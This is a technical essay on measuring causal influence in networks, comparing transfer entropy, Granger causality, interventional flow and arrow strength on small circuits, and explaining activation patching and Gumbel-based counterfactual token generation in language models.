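Khanzadeh and colleagues prove that more observations cannot replace such interventions. Suppose two models fit all the recordings perfectly but disagree on 40% of the permitted interventions. Someone with only the recordings must make the same predictions whichever model is true. If those predictions are wrong on less than 20% of the interventions under the first model, they must be wrong on more than 20% under the second. The worst-case error is therefore at least half the disagreement between the models, however many recordings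 there are.

They instead choose an intervention on which the remaining candidate models disagree, discard those that predicted the result incorrectly, and repeat. For the classifiers trained on coloured digits, it took an average of 13.6 edits per image before the remaining candidates agreed, to within a tolerance, on every permitted edit up to a set size. The resulting certificate is guaranteed to be correct only if one of the candidates describes the network correctly. If a network bypassed a unit that all the candidates relied on, the certificate could be wrong without warning. Twenty extra random interventions exposed 69% of these faulty certificates.

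### Bounds for a single edge

Even where the data can't determine a counterfactual probability, they can restrict it to a range. Consider the probability that changing M from 0 to 1, with the noise fixed, would change X from 0 to 1. For binary M and X, this is the share of trials on which the noise selects "copy M" from the four possible functions. Write q1 for how often X is 1 when M is 1, and q0 for how often X is 1 when M is 0. Since M is independent of the noise,

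q1 = P(always 1) + P(copy M)

q0 = P(always 1) + P(invert M)

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives P(copy M) = q1 − q0 + P(invert M), so P(copy M) is at least q1 − q0. It can't exceed q1 because a copying node sends 1 whenever M is 1. It can't exceed 1 − q0 either, because a copying node sends 0 whenever M is 0. Together,

max(0, q1 − q0) ≤ P(copy M) ≤ min(q1, 1 − q0)

These are the bounds of Jin Tian and Judea Pearl, which Sani and colleagues recover from the four functions. For the edges of the relay circuit, they give:

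| Transmission | q1 | q0 | Bounds on P(copy M) | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z, fair | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 |
| M XOR Z, Z fair | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 |
| M XOR Z, Z is 1 on 49% of trials | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.02 to 0.51 | 0.51 |
| M XOR Z, Z is 1 on 10% of trials | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 to 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Z, which is 1 on 10% of trials | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 to 0.1 | 0 |

In the fair case, the two edges have the same interval, and their true influences lie at opposite ends of it. With Z at 10%, the interval for M XOR Z excludes zero, so the data prove that M influences this edge. The lower end corresponds to a node that copies M on 80% of trials and sends a fair coin flip on the rest.

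The last row shows why a bound rules out less than the measure-zero argument does. A node that copies M on 10% of trials, inverts it on another 10%, and otherwise sends 0 would produce the same frequencies as Z. Such an exact balance would be a coincidence, but the bounds allow for it.

We can also express the influence in bits. Flipping M flips X under both "copy M" and "invert M", so the probability of a flip is at least the difference between q1 and q0. If M is fair and Z is 1 on 10% of trials, I(M; X | W) is therefore between 0.8 and 1 bit. The lower bound of 0.8 is tighter than the earlier one, I(M; X), which is 0.531 bits here.

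Data can narrowly bound a probability across all trials without constraining the counterfactual outcome of a single trial at all. In the earlier example of a node that flips its message on 11% of trials, P(copy M) lies between 0.78 and 0.89, so P(invert M) lies between 0 and 0.11. On the trial where M was 1 and the node sent 0, the node would have sent 1 under M = 0 only if its function on that trial was "invert M". This has probability P(invert M) divided by 0.11, which can be anything from 0 to 1. The two nodes in that example would have sent 1 with probabilities of 100% and 11%, both within this range.

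All these intervals assume that we know the frequencies exactly. Estimating them from a limited number of trials makes the intervals wider.

### Assumptions that close the interval

The usual way to get a single number is to assume monotonicity, which means that changing M from 0 to 1 never changes X from 1 to 0. The function "invert M" then has probability zero, and P(copy M) equals q1 − q0. This assumption is reasonable for a node that adds M to some noise and fires above a threshold. But M XOR Z violates it, because X inverts M whenever Z is 1. Assuming monotonicity would give a P(copy M) of 0.8 instead of 0.9 when Z is 1 on 10% of trials, and zero instead of 0.5 when Z is fair. The data can refute monotonicity if q1 is less than q0, but they can't confirm it.

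Another option is to record a noise variable Z that we know M does not cause. If we group the trials by Z, the bounds for M XOR Z shrink to a single value within each group. For a fair Z, averaging the two values gives the correct answer of 0.5.

No single dataset needs to include all the variables. Sani and colleagues study two trials of different treatments for the same disease, where no patient received both, and show that combining the trials can narrow the bounds for each treatment. For example, suppose one dataset contains M and X, which look like independent fair coins. Another contains X and a second bit that M does not influence and that always equals X. X is then determined by something M can't change, so the interval for P(copy M) shrinks from 0–0.5 with the first dataset alone to 0 with both.

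If the interval is still too wide, Sani and colleagues suggest choosing the model with the highest entropy among those that fit. For an edge that looks like a fair coin independent of M, this gives each of the four functions a probability of 0.25, so P(copy M) is 0.25, which is wrong for both edges of the relay circuit. Maximizing entropy is a convention for picking one number and adds no evidence about the node.

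Considering several edges together can also reveal more than their separate intervals. In the relay circuit, the bits on the two routes differ exactly when M is 1, so changing M with the noise fixed must flip exactly one of them. The probability that flipping M flips the bit through A1 and the corresponding probability for C1 therefore add up to 1. If M is fair, the two influences add up to 1 bit. We can determine this total from recordings of M and the two routes, but not how it is divided between the routes.

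## From the node to the output: carrying information and having an effect

In the relay circuit, M has no influence on the edge that carries Z, but cutting that edge makes the output independent of M. We therefore can't infer how each node affects the output just from how the message reaches each node.

### The zero weights and the gate

The two counterexamples from Venkatesh and colleagues were a node that tracks M but whose outgoing weights are all zero, and a gate that carries no information about M but affects the output. To rank edges, Venkatesh and colleagues multiply a node's flow by the size of each outgoing weight, which correctly gives zero for the first node. But this fails if the zero weights come one layer later, because the node then gets a nonzero score for sending M along a heavily weighted edge to a neighbour whose own outgoing weights are all zero.

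In the gate, W is 0 or −2 with equal probability, and the output is M if W is 0 and zero otherwise. W has no M-information flow, because it is independent of M and the only other activation in its layer is M itself. If M is a fair bit, the output is 1 on a quarter of trials, so its entropy is 0.81 bits. Someone who knows M still has 0.5 bits of uncertainty on average, which leaves 0.31 bits of information about M in the output. What happens to this information depends on how we intervene:

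| What we do to W | Output | Information about M in the output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | M if W is 0, otherwise 0 | 0.31 bits |
| Delete the node, which sets W to 0 | M | 1 bit |
| Hold W at −2 | always 0 | 0 bits |
| Replace W with an independent draw from its distribution | M on a random half of trials, otherwise 0 | 0.31 bits |

If M were a protected attribute that someone wanted to remove from the output, pruning this node would make the problem worse, while holding it at −2 would solve the problem but make the output useless. The independent draw changes the output on a quarter of the trials but leaves the information about M unchanged. So a node's effect on the output differs from its effect on how the output depends on M.

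Comparing W with the output instead of with M would have revealed the gate, because I(W; output) is also 0.31 bits. But the node with zero weights may also predict the output if M reaches the output by another route.

### Four ways to measure the link

The simplest measure of the link between a node A and the output Y is their mutual information, I(A;Y). It is symmetric, so it can't show which of the two affects the other, and it can be positive just because both respond to a common source.

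If activity unfolds over time, we can instead measure how well A predicts Y. In *Measuring Information Transfer* (2000), Schreiber defined the transfer entropy from A to Y as the information that A's past provides about Y's next state beyond what Y's own past provides:

T(A → Y) = I(next Y; past of A | past of Y)

Schreiber applied transfer entropy to the heart rate and breathing of a sleeping patient with sleep apnea. The mutual information between one signal and a delayed copy of the other was nearly the same in both directions, but the transfer entropy was larger from heart to breath than from breath to heart over a wide range of resolutions. Schreiber noted that both signals could still be responding to an external trigger.

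Granger causality, which gave the misleading result for Alice and Bob, uses the same idea with linear models. It compares the variances of the prediction errors without and with A's past:

G(A → Y) = ln(error variance without A's past / error variance with A's past)

*Granger causality and transfer entropy are equivalent for Gaussian variables* (Barnett, Barrett and Seth, 2009) proves that G is twice the transfer entropy if the variables are Gaussian and both measures use natural logarithms. For example, if including A's past in the prediction halves the error variance, G is 0.69 and the transfer entropy is 0.35 nats (0.5 bits).

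These measures all use recordings alone. Ay and Polani (2006), in *Information Flows in Causal Networks*, proposed an interventional measure, which they compared to pouring dye into a river and looking for it downstream. We set A from outside to values drawn at random with A's usual frequencies, and compute the mutual information between A and Y in the resulting system. Write P(y | do a) for the probability of output y when someone sets A to a. Then

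flow(A → Y) = average of log2 [P(y | do a) / P*(y)]

where P*(y) is the average of P(y | do a) over the usual frequencies of A. Since we set A ourselves, A and Y can no longer depend on each other through a common source. We can also set B to some value b while we vary A. Repeating the calculation for each b, and averaging with B's usual frequencies, gives flow(A → Y | do B). (This "information flow" is different from M-information flow, which requires no intervention.)

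Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying causal influences*, intervene on the arrow from A to Y instead of on the node. They imagine the arrow as a wire, cut it, and feed the open end with an independent random copy of A. The output then has the distribution

P_cut(y | b) = sum over a' of P(a') × P(y | a', b)

The strength of the arrow is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original system and the cut one. This is a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are, and it is zero exactly when they are the same:

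strength(A → Y) = average of log2 [P(y | a, b) / P_cut(y | b)]

The average is over the uncut system. In an example from Janzing and colleagues, A is a patient's decision to get vaccinated, B is the patient's age and Y is infection. Cutting the arrow from A to Y means giving out the same number of doses at random, regardless of who asked for one. The arrow's strength measures how much this changes the relationship between patients' decisions and infection.

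### Copying and XOR

These measures give different results on two small circuits. In the copy circuit, A and B both copy the same fair bit, and Y takes only B as input. In the XOR circuit, A and B are independent fair bits, and Y = A XOR B.

In the copy circuit, A always equals Y, so I(A;Y) is 1 bit. But A has no effect on Y, like the earlier node with zero outgoing weights. Setting A leaves Y unchanged, so the flow is zero. Cutting an unused arrow from A to Y also changes nothing, so the strength is zero too.

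In the XOR circuit, A and Y are independent, so I(A;Y) is zero. The flow is also zero if we only set A, because B is still a fair coin flip, so Y is 0 half the time whatever value we choose for A. If we also set B, Y equals A when B is 0 and the opposite of A when B is 1, so flow(A → Y | do B) is 1 bit. The strength is also 1 bit. In the intact circuit, A and B determine Y, so P(y | a, b) is 1 on every trial. After the cut, Y is a coin flip, so P_cut(y | b) is 1/2, and log2(1 / 0.5) = 1.

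A third circuit combines the other two. A and B copy the same fair bit, and Y = A XOR B. Ay and Polani and Janzing and colleagues both use versions of this matched XOR circuit. Since A and B always agree, Y is always 0, and no recording shows any dependence between Y and anything else. But changing A alone would change Y on every trial. The following table gives all the results in bits, with the gate for comparison:

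| Measure | Copy circuit | XOR circuit | Matched XOR circuit | Gate (A is W, B is M) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I(A;Y) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.31 |
| I(A;Y \| B) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| flow(A → Y) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.31 |
| flow(A → Y \| do B) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| strength(A → Y) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

Transfer entropy has no separate row because it equals I(A;Y) if each step uses fresh random bits. Y's past then gives no information about Y's next state. The same is true of a feedforward network that processes unrelated examples one at a time.

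Intervening corrects the error in the copy circuit but not the one in the XOR circuit. An experimenter who sets A many times and watches Y will conclude that A does nothing, unless the experiment also controls B or compares trials with the same B. So we need to know both whether a measure is interventional and what it holds fixed.

In these circuits, setting B also gives the counterfactual answer, because Y is a deterministic function of A and B, and no noise is left to redraw once both have values. The flow with B set is H(A) times the share of trials on which flipping A would flip Y, as in the earlier formula for the message's influence on an edge. If Y had noise of its own, setting B would not be enough, for the same reason that setting M was not enough in the relay circuit.

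### What to hold fixed

Sometimes we want the total effect of a node, including what it does through other nodes, so we shouldn't always hold everything else fixed. Ay and Polani consider the node that supplies the shared bit in the matched XOR circuit. Flipping this source flips both A and B, so Y stays at 0 and the flow from the source to Y is zero. If we set B to a fixed value, flipping the source flips only A, and the flow is 1 bit. Unlike the flow of water in a river, this flow can increase when one of its two routes is blocked.

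Both figures are correct. The zero is the one to use for finding out whether stimulating the source would change the output, and the 1 bit is the one to use for finding out whether the route through A works. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2019) recommends pairing every causal measure with an easily interpreted question that it answers, which would prevent much of the confusion about such cases.

Janzing and colleagues object to flow(A → Y | do B) because it depends on why A and B agree. If A copies B in the matched XOR circuit, instead of both copying a shared source, then setting B also sets A. A can no longer vary, so the flow falls from 1 bit to zero. If B copies A instead, setting B doesn't affect A, and the flow is 1 bit. Yet A, B and Y have the same joint distribution in both cases, and Y computes the same function of A and B.

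Janzing and colleagues propose locality as one postulate for a measure of strength, meaning that the strength of an arrow into Y should depend only on how Y responds to its direct causes and on their joint distribution. Measuring strength by cutting the arrow satisfies this postulate and gives 1 bit either way. This seems right if we want to know what the connection from A to Y does. But if we already control B and want to know what A would add, the zero is informative, because a node that only copies B adds nothing. Janzing and colleagues say they don't regard measures that violate their postulates as inappropriate, because the right measure may depend on its purpose.

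Their postulates also exclude the average causal effect, a common measure in medicine and the social sciences. For binary variables, it is the probability that Y is 1 when someone sets A to 1, minus that probability when someone sets A to 0. In the XOR circuit, both probabilities are 1/2, so the average causal effect is zero. But if an arrow's strength is zero, we should be able to remove it and still explain the recordings. Without the arrow from A to Y, we couldn't explain why A and B together always determine Y.

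### Inputs that never occur together

Both the flow with B set and the strength depend on how Y would respond to combinations of inputs that may never occur. Ay and Polani show this with two versions of a circuit in which A and B copy the same fair bit. In one version, Y copies A. In the other, Y copies A if A and B agree, and is a fair coin flip if they differ. A and B never differ unless someone intervenes, so recordings alone can't distinguish the two versions.

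When A and B differ, however, A has full control over Y in the first version and only partial control in the second. The flow from A with B set is 1 bit in the first version and 0.31 bits in the second, while cutting the arrow gives 1 bit and 0.42 bits. No formula based on recordings could give both values for either measure, even if we knew that the only possible arrows were those from A and B to Y.

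An intervention can produce the missing combination, but we still have to decide how much weight to give it. Mutual information and transfer entropy ignore combinations that never occur, whereas flow and strength count them as if A and B varied independently. If a network's inputs guarantee that two nodes always agree, an effect that appears only when they disagree is a property of the network's wiring but never occurs in normal use.

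### When recordings are enough

If B is recorded and independent of A, we can often do without an intervention. For an output with two direct causes A and B, Janzing and colleagues prove that

strength(A → Y) = I(A;Y | B) + D

where D is the divergence between two distributions of Y given B, one from the intact system and one from the system with the arrow cut. D is zero if A and B are independent. The strength is then an ordinary conditional mutual information that we can calculate from recordings, as the XOR circuit and the gate illustrate. In the matched XOR circuit, the conditional mutual information is zero and D supplies the whole bit.

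*Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (2020) gives the same result for several independent causes, where the strength of each arrow is the information between that cause and Y given all the other causes. But we have to know that these variables are the causes of Y. If the roles in the copy circuit were reversed, so that Y read only A, the recordings would be the same. We therefore have to get the graph from a source other than the recordings, such as the anatomy of a brain or the code of a network.

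In the relay circuit, this result gives each of the two edges into B2 a strength of 1 bit, because the edges are independent of each other. M does not influence the edge that carries Z, yet B2's output depends equally on both edges. M-information flow marks both. Under the impossibility theorem, marking the edge that carries Z is a mistake, but it isn't one for a surgeon who wants to know which connections would disrupt the output if severed. M-information flow is still not a reliable guide for the surgeon, because it misses the gate.

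### Strengths that do not add up

Cutting either edge into B2 costs 1 bit, and so does cutting both. We therefore can't treat strengths as shares of a total, and redundancy causes the opposite problem. Janzing and colleagues give the example of an encoder that sends several copies of a fair bit to a decoder, which goes with the majority. With three copies, the results are:

| Arrows into the decoder that we cut | Chance that the decoder still outputs the right bit | Joint strength |
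|---|---|---|
| One | 100% | 0 bits |
| Two | 75% | 0.42 bits |
| All three | 50% | 1 bit |

If we tested these arrows one at a time, we would conclude that none of them matters, yet removing all three would destroy the decoder's output. No choice of input to a single cut arrow could reveal this, because the other two copies always outvote the one we changed. To find such a group, we have to cut several arrows together, and the number of possible groups grows exponentially with the number of arrows, like the number of subsets in the search for M-information flow.

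### Influence that the past already predicts

Transfer entropy conditions on Y's past to remove information that Y already had. For example, if two nodes alternate in step, their delayed mutual information is 1 bit even though nothing passes between them, and conditioning correctly removes that bit. But conditioning can also remove real influence.

Suppose that A and Y each copy the other's state at every step, starting from opposite values. Each then alternates between 0 and 1, so each node's past predicts its next state perfectly and the transfer entropy is zero in both directions. Ay and Polani compare this with two nodes that each invert their own state at every step, regardless of the other's. Both pairs produce the same recordings, but Ay and Polani's measure of flow is 1 bit for the copying pair and zero for the inverting pair. *Data-driven causal analysis of observational biological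 time series* lists the copying case as a false negative of Granger causality, caused by a lack of randomness.

No observational measure could distinguish these two systems, as Janzing and colleagues point out. They then add some noise, so that each copy is wrong with a small probability. An observer can now tell from the recordings who copies whom, but transfer entropy is still a poor guide to the size of the effect. With errors on 10% of copies, the transfer entropy is 0.21 bits and the strength of the arrow is 0.53 bits. With errors on 1% of copies, the transfer entropy falls to 0.06 bits, while the strength rises to 0.92 bits. The transfer entropy falls because the more reliably Y copies A, the less A's past adds to a prediction based on Y's own past.

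Lizier and Prokopenko (2008), in *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect*, found the same pattern in a larger system. They studied a cellular automaton, a row of cells that are each 0 or 1. At every step, each cell updates its state by a fixed rule based on its own state and those of its two neighbours. The rule they chose, number 54, produces a regular repeating background crossed by moving patterns called gliders. They measured the link from each cell to its neighbour on the right:

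| Measure | Average, in bits |
|---|---|
| Transfer entropy, given 16 past states of the receiving cell | 0.080 |
| The same, also given the receiving cell's other neighbour | 0.193 |
| Ay and Polani's flow, with the other two inputs set | 0.523 |
| Transfer entropy, given one past state and the other neighbour | 0.521 |

In the background, a cell's history almost completely predicts its next state, so the transfer entropy is close to zero. The flow is not, because changing a neighbour's state would change what the cell does next. In the gliders, the transfer entropy is high in the direction of travel, while the flow is about the same as in the background. Lizier and Prokopenko argue that both results are correct. The transfer entropy shows where new information arrives, and the flow shows where the rule makes one cell depend on another, which is nearly everywhere.

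The last row of the table is useful to someone who can't intervene. With only one past state, the transfer entropy conditions on just the inputs that the rule uses, and it comes very close to the interventional figure. Lizier and Prokopenko recommend this version as the next best option, but it requires knowing which inputs the rule uses. When they applied the first version to cells two places apart, the transfer entropy was positive, even though no cell can affect another at that distance in one step. It was positive because of a correlation with the true source in between, and conditioning on the cells in between reduced it to zero.

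### Whose bit it is

*Information Flows?* (James, Barnett and Crutchfield, 2015) criticises the word "transfer". In its first example, A is a fair coin flipped at every step, and Y's next state is the XOR of the current states of A and Y. The transfer entropy from A to Y is 1 bit, all of Y's entropy. But neither A's past nor Y's past alone reveals anything about Y's next state, and if we condition on A first, Y's past appears to provide the whole bit. The paper concludes that the bit comes from both together and that transfer entropy wrongly assigns it to A.

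Their second example is the XOR circuit, repeated over time with fresh bits. The transfer entropy from each input to the output is zero, so it underestimates the input's influence. Conditioning on the other input gives 1 bit for each, which James and colleagues say is again misattributed. They attribute this to the belief that conditioning on a variable only subtracts its contribution, when it also adds synergy.

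The argument also applies to measures other than transfer entropy. M-information flow assigns 1 bit to each of two edges that jointly carry 1 bit, and so does the measure based on cutting arrows. James and colleagues conjecture that Ay and Polani's measure has this flaw too. They suggest counting only the unique information from A, if researchers can agree on a formula for it. They also suggest drawing networks with links that can join more than two nodes.

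The argument is a reason to reject these measures if they are used to quantify how much of Y's information came from A, since giving 1 bit to each of two sources is then a mistake. But 1 bit is correct for both sources if the goal is to determine what would happen to Y without A's contribution. In the first example from James and colleagues, changing A while holding Y's previous state fixed always changes Y's next state. Counting only unique information would give zero to both inputs of an XOR, even though randomizing either one makes the output equally likely to be 0 or 1.

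### The case for measuring prediction

In *Granger causality is designed to measure effect, not mechanism*, Barrett and Barnett (2013) respond to critics who complained that Granger causality values do not match the sizes of the coefficients in the equations that generated the data. They argue that this is an advantage, because changing a signal's units changes its coefficients but not how well it predicts another signal, so Granger causality stays the same.

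The critics also describe a case in which one signal is completely determined by another's past, and its Granger causality to that other signal is zero. Barrett and Barnett consider zero correct because a redundant signal has no independent influence. This is true of prediction, but the equations may still use the redundant signal, as Y uses A when the two copy each other, and then changing it would change the other signal. Barrett and Barnett use "effect" to mean a reduction in prediction error, not the result of an intervention, so their title is easy to misread.

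A later reply to other critics, *Solved problems and remaining challenges for Granger causality analysis in neuroscience* (2017), relies on neuroscientists' distinction between functional and effective connectivity. Functional connectivity describes statistical relationships between recorded signals, and Granger causality can give these relationships a direction. Effective connectivity describes the mechanism that produces the signals. Barnett and colleagues had already conceded that only perturbing a system can unambiguously identify its physical causal structure.

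This seems a good defence of the measure, but not of everything researchers have done with it. A doctor who wants early warning of a seizure needs only a signal that predicts it, whether or not the signal causes it, but a surgeon deciding which tissue to remove needs to know what removing it would do. James and colleagues likewise object only to interpreting transfer entropy as a flow, not to using it as a measure of reduced uncertainty.

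A middle position is to use prediction as evidence that an influence exists, but not as a measure of its size. *When Two Become One* recommends this for transfer entropy in studies of the brain, and *One Thing Leads to Another* (2026), an overview of causal discovery from time series, notes that predictive causality implies structural causality under certain conditions. A positive result can support an influence if the analyst has recorded the common causes and conditioned on them. A result of zero is much weaker evidence against an influence, since nodes that copy each other perfectly also produce zero.

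## Counterfactuals inside an artificial network, and the choices they require

In a trained artificial network, we can run an input, change one thing, run it again and compare the two runs, which nobody can do with a moment in a living brain. We can also inspect everything in the network. The weights give the function that each node computes. A forward pass, which takes an input through all the layers once, is deterministic, so the same input always produces the same activations. The impossibility proof relied on noise hidden inside a node, but here the noise is the rest of the input, which we have. In an artificial version of the relay circuit, for example, M and Z would both be input bits, so we could change M and keep the same Z.

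### Activation patching in three steps

The standard experiment of this kind is activation patching. *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (Anderson, Wang and Visweswaran, 2026) uses it to find where a model handles a sensitive attribute such as sex. The paper describes three forward passes. The clean run uses an input x, and the corrupted run uses an input x' with a different value of the attribute. The patched run uses x but replaces one component's activation with its value from the corrupted run. The component's effect is the change in an output metric between the clean and patched runs. A common metric is the difference between two logits, the scores a network computes for each possible answer before turning them into probabilities.

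Patching follows Pearl's general recipe for a counterfactual, which Bleher (2026), in *The Tangled Web They Weave*, applies to small networks:

1. Fix the input. In general, this step (abduction) means inferring the noise of the actual trial from what happened. In a network we have the input, so there is nothing to infer.
2. Replace the activation and leave the rest of the network's equations alone (action).
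3. Recompute everything downstream of the replaced activation (prediction).

Replacing an activation can change the output directly or by changing other nodes on the way. Let a be the activation of node A on the input x, and let a' be its replacement. Let B stand for all the nodes between A and the output, and write B(a) for their activations when A has the value a. If Y(a, b) is the output metric, with x fixed throughout, then

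total effect = Y(a', B(a')) − Y(a, B(a))

direct effect = Y(a', B(a)) − Y(a, B(a))

indirect effect = Y(a, B(a')) − Y(a, B(a))

Ordinary patching gives the total effect. To get the direct effect, we also patch the later nodes back to their clean values. To get the indirect effect, we keep A at its clean value and give the later nodes the values they would have had under a'. (Many papers treat the change of input as the cause and A as a route that it takes. They then use the name "indirect effect" for what is the total effect here.)

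The direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect if the output is a sum of contributions from A and B. Transformers, the networks behind most language models, come close to this because each component adds its output to a running sum, the residual stream. But the effects don't always add up to the total. Suppose B copies A and the output is A × B. Changing A from 1 to 0 then has a total effect of −1, but the direct and indirect effects are also −1 each, so they sum to −2.

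The result can also depend on which run we call clean. Suppose that two components, A and B, both copy a feature that is 1 in one input and 0 in the other, and that we patch only A:

| Output | Feature is 1, patch A to 0 | Feature is 0, patch A to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A AND B | falls from 1 to 0 | stays at 0 |
| A OR B | stays at 1 | rises from 0 to 1 |

The middle column shows whether A is necessary for the output, and the right-hand column shows whether A alone can produce it. Patching in only one direction would make A appear to do nothing in one of these circuits. For this reason, Joshi and colleagues endorse Heimersheim and Nanda's earlier recommendation to patch in both directions.

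### What to hold fixed when the message changes

Even if we know all the functions, we still have to choose what should stay the same when the message changes. One example is a network that adds two whole numbers, a and b, modulo p. Each number is from 0 to p − 1, and the sum wraps around to 0 when it reaches p. All pairs of inputs are equally likely, and one node holds the sum. Because b is uniform, the sum is uniform for any given a, so the node's mutual information with a is zero.

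Does a influence the node? If we change a and hold b fixed, the sum always changes. If we change a and hold a + b fixed, the sum stays the same and b changes instead. Both b and a + b are statistically independent of a, so either could serve as the noise. So could b + 2a, or b + ka for any whole number k. If we hold b + ka fixed, raising a by 1 changes the sum by 1 − k. For p = 7, start from a = 3 and b = 5, which gives a sum of 1, and change a to 4:

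| Held fixed | New b | New sum |
|---|---|---|
| b | 5 | 2 |
| a + b | 4 | 1 |
| b + 2a | 3 | 0 |
| b − a | 6 | 3 |

The earlier measure of influence, I(M; X | W), is log2 7 (2.81 bits) if the noise W is b, and zero if W is a + b.

The rule that M must not cause the noise determines what counts as noise only if we know where the inputs come from. If two people choose a and b separately, changing a does not change b, so b is the noise. If someone chooses a total first and then splits it into two payments, a + b is the noise, and a has no influence on the node. The network, its weights and the distribution of its inputs are the same in both cases. Most people would hold b fixed, because a and b are separate entries in the input.

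Most features of natural text have no such layout. Suppose the message is the person's occupation in the sentence "The nurse finished her shift". We could replace "nurse" with "plumber" and keep "her", or also change "her" to "his", because occupation and pronoun tend to vary together in ordinary writing. The activations from these two corrupted runs may differ, so patching them in may give different effects. The choice of counterfactual prompt therefore partly defines what the experiment measures.

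Anderson and colleagues construct both kinds of counterfactual for records about individual people. The first flips the sensitive attribute and leaves every other feature unchanged. For the second, they also change the features that a language model predicts would have changed as a result. They had no true counterfactuals for comparison, so they checked the second kind against causal relations that an algorithm had inferred from the data. They acknowledge that the benefit of their method depends on the causal model behind the counterfactuals.

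*Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (Strobel, Azeem and Leue, 2026) gives a loan example in which the two versions produce different inputs. A network rates an applicant with a high income and high expenses as a high risk. In the paper's causal model, this applicant's expenses are high because the income is high. Changing only the income to low leaves the expenses high, but if the expenses are allowed to respond, they become low too. In a case study on food assistance in the United States, Strobel and colleagues found that ignoring such dependencies more than doubled the median number of reported causes. Assuming their causal model was right, 14.9% of the reported causes were spurious.

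Each version suits a different question. Flipping one feature tests how the network responds to that feature alone, even on a strange applicant. The other version is better for asking how the network would have treated this person if their income had been lower.

### When the output is a sampled token

A language model's forward pass is deterministic, but the text it generates usually isn't. The pass assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and a program called a sampler then picks one at random, which brings back noise that isn't in the input. We can still compute exactly how a patch or a new prompt changes the probabilities, but we can't compute which token the model would have produced instead.

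Suppose that there are two tokens, A and B, and that A has a probability of 0.7 after one prompt, m, and 0.3 after another, m'. Let t be the probability that a given draw of the noise would give A after both prompts. The chance that switching prompts changes the token is then

(0.7 − t) + (0.3 − t) = 1 − 2t

The value of t can be anything from 0 to 0.3, so the chance of a change can be anything from 0.4 to 1.0. Real samplers could reach both ends. A sampler can draw a number u between 0 and 1, go through the tokens in a certain order while adding up their probabilities, and stop when the total exceeds u. The order makes no difference to the probabilities, but it matters here:

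| Sampler | When the token changes | Chance of a change |
|---|---|---|
| Always lists A first, reuses u | u is between 0.3 and 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Lists the more probable token first, reuses u | always | 1.0 |
| Draws a new u for m' | by chance | 0.58 |

The third row is an interventional experiment, because it regenerates the text with fresh noise.

These samplers are another case of nodes that agree in every recording and under every intervention. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues therefore conclude in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) that we have to specify how a model samples before we can ask what it would have written. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) shows the same problem for continuous variables, using the example of an action that rotates two-dimensional Gaussian noise by some angle. The noise has the same distribution in every direction, so the rotation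 changes each outcome but not the distribution of outcomes. A model could therefore predict every distribution perfectly and still be wrong about what would have happened on a given trial.

Two groups proposed the same sampler in 2024 to make the counterfactual definite. It uses the Gumbel-max trick, which draws an independent random number from the Gumbel distribution for each token in the vocabulary, adds it to the logarithm of that token's probability, and picks the token with the highest total. Each token is then picked with exactly the probability the model gives it. To obtain a counterfactual, we change the prompt or the model and reuse the same random numbers.

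This sampler has a property called counterfactual stability, which *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (2019) introduced. If the model produced token i, it can produce a different token j in the counterfactual only if the change multiplies j's probability by a larger factor than i's. To prove this, let p and p' be the probabilities before and after the change, and g the random numbers.

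1. Since the sampler picked i, log p(i) + g(i) is greater than log p(j) + g(j).
2. Suppose that i's probability grew by at least as large a factor as j's. Then log p'(i) − log p(i) is at least log p'(j) − log p(j).
3. Adding these two inequalities shows that log p'(i) + g(i) is still greater than log p'(j) + g(j), so i still beats j.

The sampler that lists the more probable token first lacks this property. Suppose A's probability rises from 0.4 to 0.55. Before the change, the sampler lists B first and gives A if u is above 0.6. Afterwards it lists A first, so the same u gives B even though A has become more likely.

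Stability seems a sensible convention, but it is not an empirical finding about language models. Ravfogel and colleagues justify their choice partly by its long use in models of human decisions. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, cite Haugh and Singal, who argue that whether stability is appropriate depends on the application. The guarantee may also fail when a model samples only from the most likely tokens, which is common practice.

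Stability also ties the counterfactual to the original text. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) points out that such counterfactuals always raise the probability of the token that actually occurred. With the two tokens above, A has a probability of 0.3 after m'. If A was the token after m, replaying the noise raises this to 0.3/0.7, or 0.43. The noise also belongs to a position in the text, so if the new prompt leads to one extra word near the beginning, every later random number falls on a different word. *Gumbel Machine* (2026), which rewrites student essays to fit a different score, includes a setting for how strongly the replayed noise keeps the new essay close to the old one. This may be useful for producing examples, but once the setting weakens the noise, the result is no longer a strict counterfactual.

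Anyone who controls the sampler can save its noise. Chatzi and colleagues store the state of the random number generator at each token and reuse it. They had two language models answer 2,000 questions that people had asked chatbots, then replaced one token in each answer and regenerated the rest. The new text was closer to the original with reused noise than with fresh noise. In one example, they changed a captain's name from Lyra to Maeve at the start of a story. The next sentence and a half stayed the same, but the new version went on to tell of a reunited couple instead of a lost treasure.

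In another experiment, Chatzi and colleagues had Llama 3 8B, a language model from Meta, make up 114 people with census details. The men and women had the same median income. But when the researchers changed each person's sex and replayed the same noise, most of the men would have earned the same or less had they been women, and most of the women would have earned the same or more had they been men. Comparing the medians had missed this influence of sex on income. The average change in income over all possible noise doesn't depend on the sampler, but the number of people who would earn less does, because counting them involves pairing two outcomes of the same noise.

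If nobody saved the noise used to sample a text, we have to infer it. Ravfogel and colleagues draw random numbers that would have made the Gumbel sampler produce the observed text, then reuse them to sample from an edited version of the model. The result is one of many plausible counterfactuals, and it depends on the assumption that the text came from a Gumbel sampler.

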